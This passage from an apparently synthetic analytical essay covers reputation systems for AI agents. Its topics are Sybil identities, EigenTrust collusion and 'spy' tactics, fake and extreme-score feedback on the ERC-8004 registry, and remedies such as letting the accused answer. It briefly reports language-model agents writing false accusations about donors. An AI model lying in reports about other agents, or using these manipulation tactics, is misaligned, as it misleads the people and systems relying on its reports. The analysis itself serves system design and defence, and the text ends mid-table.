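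Dues limit how much a system can punish a liar, because a liar can abandon a ruined name and return as a newcomer. In the earlier example, a lie gained the reporter 5 and had a one in four chance of exposure, so the penalty had to exceed 20. Suppose newcomers must go without two donations worth 3 each before others accept them. A liar then loses only 6 by starting again, so any greater loss of reputation has no further effect. To deter the lie, the system would have to make all newcomers, including honest ones, miss seven donations.

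An entry fee has a similar drawback. According to a passage quoted in *Cheap Pseudonyms, Privacy, and Sex Offenders* (2007), Friedman and Resnick feared that fees would exclude poor people and those unsure whether joining was worthwhile. They preferred to let participants commit to never changing their identifiers. An agent could then earn trust sooner by showing that it cannot switch to another name, but someone would have to ensure that no party received two permanent names.

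### How EigenTrust weighs reporters

Another approach is to let people create many accounts but give each account no influence until trusted agents vouch for it. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed this for file-sharing networks, where peers download files from strangers and some of the files are fake.

Each peer i keeps a score s_ij for every peer j it has dealt with, equal to its good downloads from j minus its bad ones. EigenTrust replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by their total:

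c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0).

Every peer therefore has one unit of trust to share out, however high its scores for other peers are. These shares form a matrix. With three agents, for example, A might have a score of 3 for B and 1 for C, while B and C each have a score of 1 for both of the others.

| Agent giving trust | Share to A | Share to B | Share to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
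| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent's opinion should count for more if others trust that agent, but their trustworthiness has to be worked out too. EigenTrust solves this by repetition. In each round, every agent passes on its current trust according to its row of the matrix, and a fixed fraction a goes to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. If t is the list of trust values and p shares one unit among the pre-trusted peers, the next list is

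(1 − a) × Cᵀt + a × p,

where Cᵀ is the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, so that each agent adds up what it receives.

Suppose a is 0.2 and A is the only pre-trusted peer, which starts with all the trust. In the first round, A passes on 80% of it, 0.6 to B and 0.2 to C, and the remaining 0.2 returns to A. The second round gives A 0.52, B 0.20 and C 0.28. The values swing less each round and settle at 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22.

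B and C can collude by rating only each other. Without a pre-trusted peer (a = 0), A then has no trust left after one round, and B and C pass all of it back and forth indefinitely. With a = 0.2, A keeps 0.20, but B and C still hold 0.42 and 0.38 because A has rated them both positively. If A's dealings with both had been bad, it would have given neither a positive score. EigenTrust sends the trust of a peer that has given no positive scores to the pre-trusted peers, so A would have kept everything and the colluders would have ended up with nothing. The algorithm therefore protects well against groups that no honest agent trusts, but much less well against groups that have earned some trust.

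The simulations by Kamvar and colleagues show the same pattern. When 40% of peers colluded and served only fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake if peers chose their sources at random, and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Without pre-trusted peers, collusion greatly increased the colluders' trust. Collusion also worked better when some of the colluders acted as spies. The spies served real files to earn trust, then gave all of that trust to partners that served fakes. With 500 real uploads, a group using spies could spread about 5,000 fakes, compared with about 2,500 when each colluder mixed real and fake files.

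Sybil identities can exploit the allowance for newcomers. In the simulations, peers chose a source with no trust 10% of the time to give new peers a chance to prove themselves. An attacker could fill this pool with thousands of accounts and discard each after one fake upload, leaving honest newcomers almost no chance of being chosen. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new peer solve a puzzle that computers cannot solve, but a registry for AI agents cannot use this test because it would exclude the agents too.

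### What EigenTrust does with an accusation

EigenTrust adds up only positive experience, which limits the damage from slander. Suppose B falsely reports ten bad dealings with C in the honest version of the example. B's score for C falls from 1 to −9, which EigenTrust treats as zero, and C's trust drops from 0.22 to 0.11. B would have done the same harm by simply removing its good rating. B cannot cancel A's support for C, and a thousand new accounts that nobody trusts could not harm C.

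True accusations have as little effect as false ones. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the normalized scores do not distinguish a peer that has behaved badly from one that the rater has never met. If a peer serves some customers well and cheats others, its victims can only withhold their support. A peer can mix its own experience into the final scores to avoid a source that has cheated it, but that does not warn anyone else.

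*AgentValve* (2026) sets a similar limit for payments between AI agents. An attacker cannot increase the trust that honest agents extend to its part of the network by creating more identities there.

### Who may file feedback under ERC-8004

The most widely measured registry for AI agents follows ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It gives each agent a public identity and lets others post feedback about that agent. The rules on who may post have changed since the standard's first draft.

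Under an earlier draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a client needed an agent's permission to give feedback on it, and an agent that accepted a task gave its client that permission. A later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) kept this rule and specified a signed authorization that named the client, set an expiry date and limited the number of reports. The only compulsory part of a report was a score from 0 to 100, so proof of payment and the file of supporting evidence were optional.

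Under those drafts, a rival could not accuse an agent unless that agent had accepted it as a client. False praise was easier, because an operator could authorize its own accounts. According to the later draft, authorization "only partially mitigates spam", and Sybil identities could still inflate the reputations of fake agents. A dishonest seller could also take a client's money and block the client's feedback by not signing the authorization.

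The version that went live in January 2026 no longer requires permission to post feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that any address may post unless it belongs to the target's owner or an authorized operator. The reporter needs no registration, deposit or proof of an interaction. An owner can get around the one restriction by funding a new wallet and posting from it.

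The deployed contract reliably establishes only the first of the four facts. According to documentation from Quicknode (2026), a company that runs an explorer for the registry, the contract takes the reporter's address from the sender of the transaction, so nobody can post from another agent's address without its key. Reporters can add a link to evidence and a hash, but the contract does not check the evidence. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer can acquire an agent's good reputation along with the agent.

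The standard leaves it to whoever reads the feedback to deal with Sybil identities. Xiong and colleagues explain that anyone requesting a summary score must list the reviewers to include. Other services are meant to rate reviewers and help with that choice, but none existed at the time of the study. A separate registry for independent checks of agents' work was not yet running on the main networks either.

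### How much of the feedback is genuine

Xiong and colleagues collected all feedback posted on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They classified each record by the evidence it declared and traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it. They treated reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source as likely Sybil identities.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
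| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records that declare no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A report without evidence may still be true, because a real customer may not bother to attach a receipt. Xiong and colleagues therefore also checked for payments, and found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent one of the type that agents there commonly use. The Sybil figures are less certain, since two strangers may have received their first money from the same exchange. But the largest groups of linked reviewers moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and tags, which looks more like automation than independent judgment.

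Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a typical lack of evidence. It gives an agent on Base a score of 100 for interoperability, with one vague sentence of praise and no reference to a payment or task. The explorer also marks it "hash mismatch", meaning that the evidence file does not match its published fingerprint. A formatting error could cause this, so the mark is a reason to ignore the file but does not prove tampering.

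False accusations cost as little to post as false praise. The deployed registry accepts almost any number as a score, and its summary function takes a plain average. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a new average τ, an attacker needs to post one rating of

(n + 1) × τ − n × m.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Limiting scores to 0–100 would block this attack, but 171 ratings of zero would still bring the average below 90. Those ratings would cost about 46 cents at the median price on Base.

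Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean and tying each report to a payment or task that others can verify. If the registry cannot require such evidence at first, they suggest counting reports with and without it separately. They also want the registry to limit influence "per principal rather than per address" by grouping reviewers who share a funding source or verified owner. This would treat ten accusations from one operator much as the earlier calculation does, unless the operator hid the connection by funding its wallets from ten sources.

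The figures come from the registry's first months and may be weak evidence of how AI agents report on one another. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* finds that most feedback comes from ordinary wallets and that feedback between registered agents is rare.

### Authentic reports that are false

Critics object that provenance can prove who made a claim but not that the claim is true. A rival could buy a translation from a seller, receive good work and report that it was gibberish. The rival's key, owner and receipt would all be genuine. If a receipt is required, the lie costs the price of one purchase, which may be small. In the payment data that Xiong and colleagues collected on Base, the median agent had received only $0.70 in total.

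In Zhu and colleagues' donation games, language-model agents wrote some false messages about donors, even though every writer had met the donor it described. EigenTrust's spies also had real records of good service. Similarly, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* argues that whether identifying people makes discussion more truthful depends on social norms and on how the platform works.

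Evidence can settle some complaints better than others. If the seller signed the translation it delivered, a verifier can read it and see whether it is gibberish. If the buyer says that nothing arrived, its receipt proves only that it paid. The seller may have a delivery log, but the log can be incomplete even if nobody has altered it.

Recording where a report comes from makes the other remedies against false reports harder to evade. An agent that must report under a lasting identity can lose its deposit or its credibility for lying, and it cannot recover either by opening new accounts. Readers who know who owns the reporting agent can also check whether that owner competes with the target.

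### The cost to privacy

A public record of every reporter also reveals who bought what from whom. Competitors could use an agent's reports to work out its suppliers and plans. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* warns that publishing this information by default exposes agents to economic attack and proposes a way to submit feedback without linking it to the reporter's address.

An anonymous credential lets a reporter prove that it belongs to an approved group, such as customers who paid the seller, without revealing which member it is. The system derives a code from the credential, called a nullifier, that exposes any attempt to use the credential twice. If each party can obtain only one credential, an audience can count ten reports as coming from ten parties without knowing who they are. Anonymity can also protect honest reporters from retaliation.

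But it takes away some of the benefits of provenance. The audience cannot tell whether an anonymous reporter competes with the target, and it cannot tell which reporters have lied before unless their reports share a lasting pseudonym. A system could still hold a deposit against the credential, but someone would have to show that the report was false. The seller might be able to do that by producing the translation it delivered, but only if the report identifies the order, and that may let the seller work out who complained.

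## The case for letting the accused answer

The seller accused of delivering gibberish often knows more about the case than anyone except its accuser. It may still have the translation, a log of when it sent the file and the buyer's signed acknowledgement. None of the remedies so far uses this evidence. A sceptical audience weighs only what reporters claim, penalties apply only after someone has exposed a lie, and a provenance record covers only the reporter's evidence. A right to answer lets the accused show its own evidence to everyone who received the accusation.

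Letting the accused answer can also make penalties practical. If a verifier exposes 25% of false accusations, deterring a lie worth 5 takes a penalty of 20. If innocent targets can disprove 70% of them, the penalty needed drops to about 7. For the reporter that gained 24 by winning over eight customers, it drops from 96 to about 34. That is less than the 60 an agent in good standing could expect to earn, so the reporter may have that much to lose.

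### When an answer changes the odds

Of the 1,000 agents in the calculation for sceptical audiences, reporters accused 80 defectors and 90 cooperators, so an accused agent was 47% likely to be guilty. Suppose each of the 170 can now reply and loses nothing by doing so. The innocent and the guilty will both deny the accusation, so the audience learns nothing from a denial and the chance of guilt stays at 47%.

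Free denials can even do harm if the audience gives them some weight. In Zhu and colleagues' study, cooperation fell sharply among three of the models once donors could give their own accounts.

Evidence can help distinguish the innocent from the guilty if the innocent can produce it more easily. For example, a cooperator might produce convincing evidence with probability 0.7, while a defector might forge it with probability 0.1.

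| What the target does | Defectors | Cooperators | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the accusation, as all 170 do | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Produces evidence | 8 | 63 | 11% |
| Fails to produce evidence | 72 | 27 | 73% |

Producing evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and failing to produce it multiplies them by 0.9/0.3, or 3. The size of each effect depends on the ratio between the rates for defectors and cooperators. If defectors could forge evidence half the time, producing it would lower the chance of guilt only to 39%, and if they could forge it as often as cooperators could produce it, an answer would be no more informative than a denial. The 0.1 also has to include defectors that did this particular job properly and so have genuine evidence.

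With these figures, the customer prefers an unknown seller, which has a 10% chance of being a cheat, to an accused seller, which has a 25% chance. If the accused seller answers with evidence, its chance of being a cheat falls to about 4.5%, and the customer does better to buy from it.

However, the right to answer leaves some innocent agents worse off. In the table, 27 of the 90 cooperators have no evidence to offer, perhaps because they kept no log or aren't allowed to publish a file that belongs to the client. The audience puts their chance of guilt at 73%, up from 47% without a right to answer.

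A target that cannot reach the channel is in the same position. It may never have heard of the accusation, or its operator may have been offline until the deadline passed. Its silence carries no information, so 47% is still the right estimate, but an audience that treats silence as failure will use 73%. Suppose half of all targets lack access and the audience knows this but cannot tell which half. Silence then implies a 57% chance of guilt, which is too high for targets without access and too low for those that could have answered but didn't. The system can avoid both errors by recording whether the target received notice and how long it had to respond.

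### Who has to prove what

A system can also ask the reporter, rather than the target, for evidence. Suppose a reporter can back up an accusation 60% of the time when the target is a defector and 10% of the time when it is a cooperator. The next table compares four rules for the same 1,000 agents, of which 100 are defectors.

| An accused agent is punished if | Defectors punished | Cooperators punished |
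|---|---|---|
| One reporter accuses it | 80 | 90 |
| One reporter accuses it and it produces no evidence | 72 | 27 |
| One reporter accuses it and backs up the accusation | 48 | 9 |
| Two independent reporters accuse it | 64 | 9 |

Hearing the target spares 63 cooperators and lets eight more defectors go unpunished. Waiting for a second reporter is more cautious on these numbers, sparing 81 cooperators and letting 16 more defectors go unpunished. But a second report may never come if the first makes everyone avoid the target, and colluders can supply one on demand. Any evidence the target has exists as soon as the job is done. A system that required two accusations and then heard the target would punish about 58 defectors and three cooperators.

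### Choices in designing a right to answer

Before the accused can answer a report, they have to be told about it, and the targets in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments never were. The notice has to identify the job, since a seller with thousands of customers cannot look for evidence without knowing which job the report is about. But identifying the job may reveal who complained, and a dishonest seller could then retaliate.

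The designer must then decide whether the accusation reaches the audience before the answer does. If the system holds it back, a lie that the target can disprove never does any damage, but a real cheat gains time to find more victims. Let L be what an innocent target loses for each day that an accusation stands, H the harm a defector does each day that nobody warns its customers, and P the chance that the target is guilty. Holding the accusation back is the better choice if

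(1 − P) × L > P × H.

After one accusation, when P is 47%, L must exceed 0.89 × H, so the decision is close whenever the two harms are similar. After two independent accusations, when P is 88%, L must exceed 7.1 × H. A system could therefore hold a single accusation for a short time and publish at once if a second reporter comes forward. It could also publish every accusation immediately but leave it out of the target's score until the deadline for an answer. That protects the target from programs that read only the score, but not from anyone who reads the accusation.

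Evidence has to be hard for a defector to fake. A delivery receipt signed by the buyer is better than the seller's own log. If the seller has only the log, a fingerprint of it published before the dispute at least rules out later changes.

Someone must also decide whether the evidence is good enough. If the audience decides, every reader has to repeat the work. A contributor to Ethereum's discussion forum, writing about payments held in escrow, listed several alternatives. A group of voters could judge the result, a third party that both sides trust could run the job again, or the seller could submit a cryptographic proof that it ran the job on secure hardware. Under another arrangement, the seller gets its money after a set time unless the buyer disputes the work, so nobody has to examine jobs that both sides are happy with.

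Finally, a successful answer can remove the accusation from the target's score, or it can appear as a note beside an accusation that still counts toward the score. A note is enough for a reader who opens it, but it doesn't help a target whose customers are programs that choose sellers by average rating.

### Giving the seller the first move

In *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, Jurca and Faltings (2007) have the target respond before the client makes an accusation. Unlike their earlier scheme with brokers, this design is for providers that decide separately how much care to take with each customer, so one client's report is a poor guide to the next client's experience. The design relies instead on repeat clients. Each transaction has four steps.

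1. The client chooses between the provider and a more expensive alternative that never fails.
2. If the client chooses the provider, it pays, and the provider decides whether to make an effort. Effort usually leads to good service, but accidents happen. Without effort, the service is always bad.
3. The provider sees the result. It can deliver the service, or it can admit failure and refund the full price. After a refund, the mechanism records a neutral result and does not ask the client for a report.
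4. If the provider delivers, the client files a positive or a negative report. A negative report damages the provider's reputation and costs the client a small fine.

By delivering, the provider claims that the service was good. In the model, both sides see the quality perfectly, so if the client then files a negative report, one of them must be lying. The mechanism punishes both because it has no way to identify the liar. Jurca and Faltings note that Papaioannou and Stamoulis proposed a similar rule for peer-to-peer networks in 2005, and that in experiments it deterred a range of common lying strategies.

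The running example is a pizza delivery. The client pays 1 for a pizza, which is worth 2 to them if it arrives warm and nothing if it arrives cold. Trying to deliver promptly costs the provider 0.8 and succeeds 99% of the time. A local restaurant charges 1.2 for a pizza that is certain to be warm. If the provider always tries to deliver promptly and refunds late orders, it earns an average of 0.19 per order, and the client gains an average of 0.99, compared with 0.80 at the restaurant.

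The provider could save 0.8 by delivering late and keeping the money, but the client would then leave for good. For the threat of leaving to deter the provider, the client's next order must be worth at least 84% as much to the provider as the present one. At the discount rate Jurca and Faltings assume, the client must order at least once every six weeks.

This honest outcome is not the only equilibrium. Complaining costs a fine, and the provider may threaten to turn away clients that complain, so a client may put up with an occasional cold pizza and report that it was fine. The restaurant limits how often this can happen. If a share γ of deliveries arrives cold, the client's average gain is (1 − γ) × 2 − 1, and it will stay only if this is at least the 0.80 it could get at the restaurant. That requires γ to be no more than 0.1. In general, if p is the price, ρ the extra share that the alternative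 charges and u the value of good service, the bound is

γ ≤ pρ/u,

provided that pρ is larger than the loss from unavoidable accidents, as it is here. At least 90% of the reports are therefore true. If the restaurant charged 1.1, at least 95% would be. The bound applies to equilibria in which neither side could do better without making the other worse off. A client can reduce the share of false reports further by complaining every time, despite the fine, until the provider expects honesty from it.

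This bound limits only false praise. Jurca and Faltings give a separate argument for false accusations, about clients that have an outside reason to harm the provider. The fine of 0.01 in the pizza example would not stop such a client. In one version of the example, a negative report costs the provider 2.5, as much as it earns from about 13 orders.

The provider knows that the pizza arrived warm, so it can tell from the first false complaint that the client lied. From then on it can make no effort on that client's orders and refund them all. A client who gets a refund cannot file a report, so the attack ends after one false accusation. If honest clients sometimes misreport by accident, the provider cannot be sure that a false complaint is a lie. It will keep serving a client whose false complaints cost it less than it earns, which in the example means up to 7.6% of orders (0.19/2.5), and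 a careful liar can stay just below that rate.

The design therefore limits how often a client can lie about a provider, but the first false report stays on the record and does its full damage, because the provider cannot respond after the client reports. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that a client that can easily change identities could keep attacking, and that competitors could pay ordinary clients to attack for them. They also say the design does not suit general retail, where a client rarely buys from the same seller twice. AI agents that meet as strangers are in much the same position.

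The refund in step 3 can still be useful among strangers, because it settles honest failures before they become accusations. It works if providers admit only their own failures, but AI agents sometimes accept blame they do not deserve. It also assumes that a refund cancels the deal completely. A buyer that can keep a good translation and get its money back has an incentive to threaten a complaint over every job.

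### Replies on ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the registry standard for AI agents, comes closer to a right to answer because it allows a reply after an accusation. The first draft Ethereum published, in August 2025, had no way to reply. A later draft added a function called appendResponse, which attaches a file link to any piece of feedback, with an optional fingerprint of the file's contents. The draft gives the examples of an agent showing that it has paid a refund and a data service tagging feedback as spam. Anyone can call the function, and Xiong and colleagues confirm that this is still true of the version now running.

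A reply does not affect the score. Only the client that posted a piece of feedback can revoke it, and the registry's average includes all unrevoked feedback. An agent with ten ratings of 100 and one false rating of zero has an average of 90.9, and it keeps that average even after posting proof that the zero was a lie. The draft lets software count the responses to a piece of feedback and filter them by author. But a count does not distinguish a refutation from an insult, and since anyone can respond, an accuser's allies could post many responses alongside the target's.

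Few owners reply to reviews. Xiong and colleagues found that the owners of 8.5% of registered agents on Base had answered at least one review. On Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, the figure rounded to zero. Only about 56% of the agents on Base had received any feedback, so owners had replied for roughly 15% of the agents with reviews. Owners may value the function but have little to dispute. On Ethereum, for instance, the most common score was 100.

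Services that build their own scores from the registry could take replies into account. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes how the company's explorer calculates its scores. The explorer averages the feedback that clients have not revoked and adjusts for factors such as reviewers with little history, but the description includes no role for replies.

Its treatment of revoked feedback is worse for the target. A revoked report drops out of the average, but the explorer gives a lower reliability score to an agent whose history contains many revocations. Clients may revoke because they posted to the wrong agent or changed their minds, and in either case the agent did nothing wrong. A target that persuades several accusers to withdraw false reports could therefore lose part of its reputation. A rival could even lower the target's score by posting accusations and then revoking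 them.

The draft standard includes a separate registry that could supply the missing judgment. Through it, an agent's owner or operator can ask a validator to check a piece of work. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100 and can link to its evidence. An accused seller could request such a check and cite the result in its reply. However, the seller would choose the validator, so readers would have to know which validators to trust, and the registry was not yet running on the main networks. Xiong and colleagues recommend that reporters put up a stake and lose it if their report is successfully disputed. That would require rules on who may open a dispute and who settles it, which the standard lacks.

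### Hotels that reply to reviews

A hotel's reply on a review site works much like a reply under ERC-8004. It appears next to the review and doesn't change the review's rating. Proserpio and Zervas (2017), in *Online reputation management*, still found that hotels that replied gained 0.12 stars on average and received 12% more reviews.

Hotels tend to start replying to reviews after their ratings have dropped, and some of those ratings would have recovered anyway, so simply comparing ratings before and after a hotel starts replying would be misleading. Proserpio and Zervas instead compared TripAdvisor, where hotels regularly reply to reviews, with Expedia, where they almost never do. If a hotel gets better, its ratings should rise on both sites, while an effect of the replies should appear mainly on TripAdvisor.

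The replies seem to work by changing what later guests write. Once a hotel started to respond, it received fewer negative reviews, and the negative ones were longer. Proserpio and Zervas argue that dissatisfied guests are less willing to post a short complaint they could not defend if they expect the hotel to examine it. INFORMS's *Want to improve your business's online ratings?*, a summary from the study's publisher, adds that guests were no more satisfied than before. These results suggest that even a reply that cannot itself change the score can discourage careless accusations, if reporters expect someone to read them closely. The study does not show which of the missing reviews would have been false, and a guest with a true complaint but no proof might also have stayed silent.

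Chevalier, Dover and Mayzlin (2018), in *Channels of Impact*, also studied hotels before and after they began to reply, and compared review sites in a similar way. They too found that replies led to more reviews, but especially negative ones. They argue that guests write to influence the hotel as well as other travellers, and that a reply shows them the management is listening. The findings of the two studies therefore differ on whether replies reduce the number of complaints. Either way, the effect depends on guests thinking about how the hotel will react, so it may not extend to a rival's agent that has set out to destroy a competitor and already expects a denial.

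### The duty to investigate credit reports

United States law gives people a much stronger right against false credit records. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer who disputes an item can require the credit bureau to investigate it free of charge, normally within 30 days. The bureau must consider the evidence the consumer submits and pass the dispute on to the lender or other business that supplied the item. It must correct or delete any item that it finds to be wrong or cannot verify.

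The credit law puts the burden of proof on the accuser by requiring that a disputed item be removed if nobody can verify it. Under ERC-8004, an accusation without evidence counts until its author withdraws it. In the earlier comparison, the rule that required reporters to back up their accusations punished the fewest cooperators after a single accusation, but it also let 52 of the 100 defectors escape, and a credit bureau faces the same trade-off.

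If an investigation does not settle the dispute, the law also lets the consumer add a short statement, and the bureau must include it, or a summary of it, in later reports. The consumer can also ask the bureau to notify people who recently received the report. A rebuttal on a typical review page reaches earlier readers only if they return to the page.

A registry for AI agents could copy most of this, but it would have to be careful about accepting a reporter's own confirmation as verification. Asking a lender to check its record may uncover an honest mistake, but a rival that invented an accusation will confirm it. The credit system can also rely on lenders being established businesses that regulators and courts can reach, whereas a report on a blockchain may come from an anonymous wallet.

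### A platform with no way to record a refutation

A system may have no way to record that a claim is false, even when everyone agrees that it is. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a case from AITRAP, a platform where language-model agents explore problems, register claims about what they observe and challenge one another's claims. Lei Zhenbing, a co-author, is affiliated with the project.

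In October 2026, a participant claimed that most of the links between AITRAP's problem areas would continue to come from a single line of exploration. At the time, five of the nine known links did. Nobody could have tested the first version of the claim, because the author had not defined a link, specified what belonged to the line or named the data that would decide it. Other agents filed three challenges, and after each one the author made the claim more precise. In the final version, the author committed to declaring the claim false if, at the first count with at least 20 links, fewer than half of them came from that line.

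A count on October 25 found that only nine of 79 links fit the claim. The author tried to change the claim's status to "refuted", but the server rejected the request because that status was not on its permitted list. The author had to publish the refutation as an ordinary post and mark the claim as "not submitted". A program that reads only the status field cannot distinguish this claim from one that was never submitted. Lei and Lei recommend adding a refuted status, which would take little work.

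This is a single case, in which an author withdrew their own prediction and nobody was accused. The fault would matter more with an accusation, because an accused agent that won its case would still have no record of the win that other agents' software could read. The challenges are also relevant, because an accusation of "careless work" is as hard to answer as the first version of the claim was to test. A system could require reporters to state what evidence would prove them wrong before their accusation counts.

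The judge's tools may also need testing. The first program that Lei and Lei used to count the links found none of the 79 in the right line, because it compared a shortened identifier with full ones. They caught the error because they had required the program to classify the nine original links correctly before accepting its result. Operators of a reputation system could run a similar test on a verifier of accusations, using cases with known answers.

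### Abuse, delay and cost

Critics of a right to answer point out that the guilty will use it too. If answering is free, every defector has a reason to answer, and reviewers must read every answer. The credit law lets bureaus dismiss frivolous disputes, but someone still has to identify them.

A deposit can discourage forgeries without shutting out innocent targets. Suppose a target gains 24 by clearing its name, as in the 20-donor example, and a forgery succeeds one time in ten. A defector then expects to gain 2.4 from trying. If it forfeits a deposit of 3 whenever the forgery fails, it also expects to lose 2.7, so it does better not to answer. An innocent target with real evidence can still expect to gain about 22.65, even if the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of genuine evidence. The deposit works because innocent targets usually know whether their evidence is real, but they must have 3 to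 spare at a time when they may be losing customers.

Late answers are a harder problem. Suppose the 20 donors would have helped the target at an even rate over 20 days. The target loses 24 in total, or 1.2 a day, because eight of them believe the lie. An answer that convinces all eight after five days saves 18 of the 24, and one that reaches only four of them saves 9. An answer after 30 days, the usual limit for a credit investigation, saves nothing. AI agents can complete many deals in an hour, so under a deadline that suits human lenders, most of the affected trade could be over before the answer arrives. A system could shorten the delay by having agents file signed receipts and deliveries as they work, so that the evidence is ready before anyone complains.

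Adjudication also costs money, and many disputes between agents may involve very little. In Xiong and colleagues' payment data, the median agent had received $0.70 in total and the mean was $16.74, so a one-dollar review would cost more than the median agent had ever received. At that level, only automatic checks make sense, such as whether a signature is valid or a file matches its published fingerprint. Human or expert review would have to be reserved for cases with more at stake.

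For some kinds of work, the parties can narrow a dispute until it is easy to settle. On Ethereum's forum, the developers of a project called AgentChain described a system for computing jobs in which the worker posts a bond and returns a result that anyone may challenge. The two sides then repeatedly split the computation to find the first step where they disagree. According to the developers, 11 rounds are enough to find that step in a job of four billion steps, and a proof of that one step decides the case. The loser forfeits its bond to the winner. The method works only if each step has a single correct result, so it could not settle whether a translation was good.

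Making the loser pay also gives the 27 innocent cooperators that have no evidence more to lose. They will probably lose their bond as well as the case if they answer, but if they stay silent to protect the bond, the audience will put their chance of guilt at 73%.

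## Whether penalties and replies silence honest reporters

A buyer that truthfully reports a gibberish translation can still lose its bond if the seller forges a receipt or the verifier misreads the evidence. If the buyer expects this, it may keep quiet, and the seller can go on cheating. Every obstacle to false reports also hinders true ones, so a designer has to know how many true reports a remedy will prevent.

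### The highest penalty that honest reporters will risk

Suppose an honest reporter gains h by reporting a cheat. A verifier wrongly judges it to be a liar with probability e, and it then pays the penalty F. Reporting is worthwhile only if

e × F < h.

If h = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the honest reporter stays silent once the penalty F exceeds 10. But in the earlier example, where a lie was worth 5 and the verifier exposed one lie in four, F had to exceed 20 to deter the liar. With these numbers, no penalty deters the liar without also silencing the honest reporter. A penalty of 15 gives the worst result, because honest reporters stop reporting and liars carry on.

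If g is the value of a lie and d is the chance of exposure, a workable penalty exists only if g/d is less than h/e, or equivalently if

d/e > g/h.

Therefore, if a liar gains N times as much as an honest reporter, the verifier must reject lies more than N times as often as true reports. Here the liar gains ten times as much, but the verifier rejects lies only five times as often. Changing the size of the penalty cannot fix this, but a more accurate verifier can.

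| Case | Penalty must exceed, to deter liars | Penalty must stay below, to keep honest reporters | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20 | 10 | None |
| Verifier wrongly rejects 1% of true reports, not 5% | 20 | 50 | 20 to 50 |
| Same improvement, but a lie is worth 24 | 96 | 50 | None |
| Verifier exposes 60% of lies, not 25% | 8.3 | 10 | 8.3 to 10 |
| Target may answer, and 10% of forged answers succeed | 7.1 | 5 | None |
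| Target may answer, and 5% of forged answers succeed | 7.1 | 10 | 7.1 to 10 |
| Original figures, plus a reward of 1 for every report the verifier accepts | 23 | 29 | 23 to 29 |

The rows with a right to answer assume that a reporter is penalized whenever the target's evidence convinces the verifier. Innocent targets expose 70% of lies this way, but guilty targets use forged evidence to get honest reporters penalized. With these gains, the arrangement works only if fewer than 7% of forgeries succeed.

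All these figures assume that honest reporters are right about what happened. In the earlier calculation for sceptical audiences, 90 of the 170 agents that honest reporters accused were innocent. If the verifier rejects 25% of those mistaken accusations and 5% of the correct ones, about 16% of honest accusations lead to a penalty, and reporters stay silent once the penalty exceeds about 3. A better verifier catches more of the mistakes and so penalises honest reporters more often, because it can establish that an accusation was untrue but not that the reporter knew. Penalties that start small and grow with repeated failures, as under EscRepVote, are easier on an honest reporter that seldom errs.

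The value of h may also be lower than 0.5. Heitz and König (2009) argue in *Reputation in Multi Agent Systems and the Incentives to Provide Feedback* that a self-interested software agent has no reason to report, because a warning helps its competitors and praise improves another agent's reputation relative to its own. If they are right, h is zero or negative, and even a small risk of a penalty will silence an agent unless the system pays it to report.

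### Retaliation on eBay

A target can also penalize the reporter. Until spring 2007, eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and published each rating immediately. A seller could therefore read a buyer's complaint before deciding how to rate that buyer.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007 and found that many sellers matched the buyer's rating. When both sides left a neutral or negative rating, or one they later withdrew, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who gave a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer, and about three days after a positive one. The correlation between the two sides' ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second, but only 0.35 when the buyer did.

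Some sellers were probably angry, but they also had practical reasons to retaliate. Future buyers could see the retaliation in the seller's history and might be less willing to complain. eBay also removed ratings if both sides agreed, so a seller who had retaliated could offer to withdraw its rating if the buyer did the same.

Such exchanges made up only about 1% of the transactions in which both sides left a rating. Bolton and colleagues argue that the threat of retaliation did more damage than the retaliation, because unhappy buyers left no rating or waited for the seller to rate first.

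Silence is hard to measure, but Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, estimated it from 51,062 rare-coin auctions in 2002. They assumed that traders either report their experience truthfully or say nothing, so each rating reveals one trader's experience. They also used the timing of ratings, since complaints usually arrive later than praise. They then calculated which rates of satisfaction and reporting would best explain the ratings, silences and dates.

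| Buyer's experience | Estimated share of transactions | Chance of reporting it before the seller has posted a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

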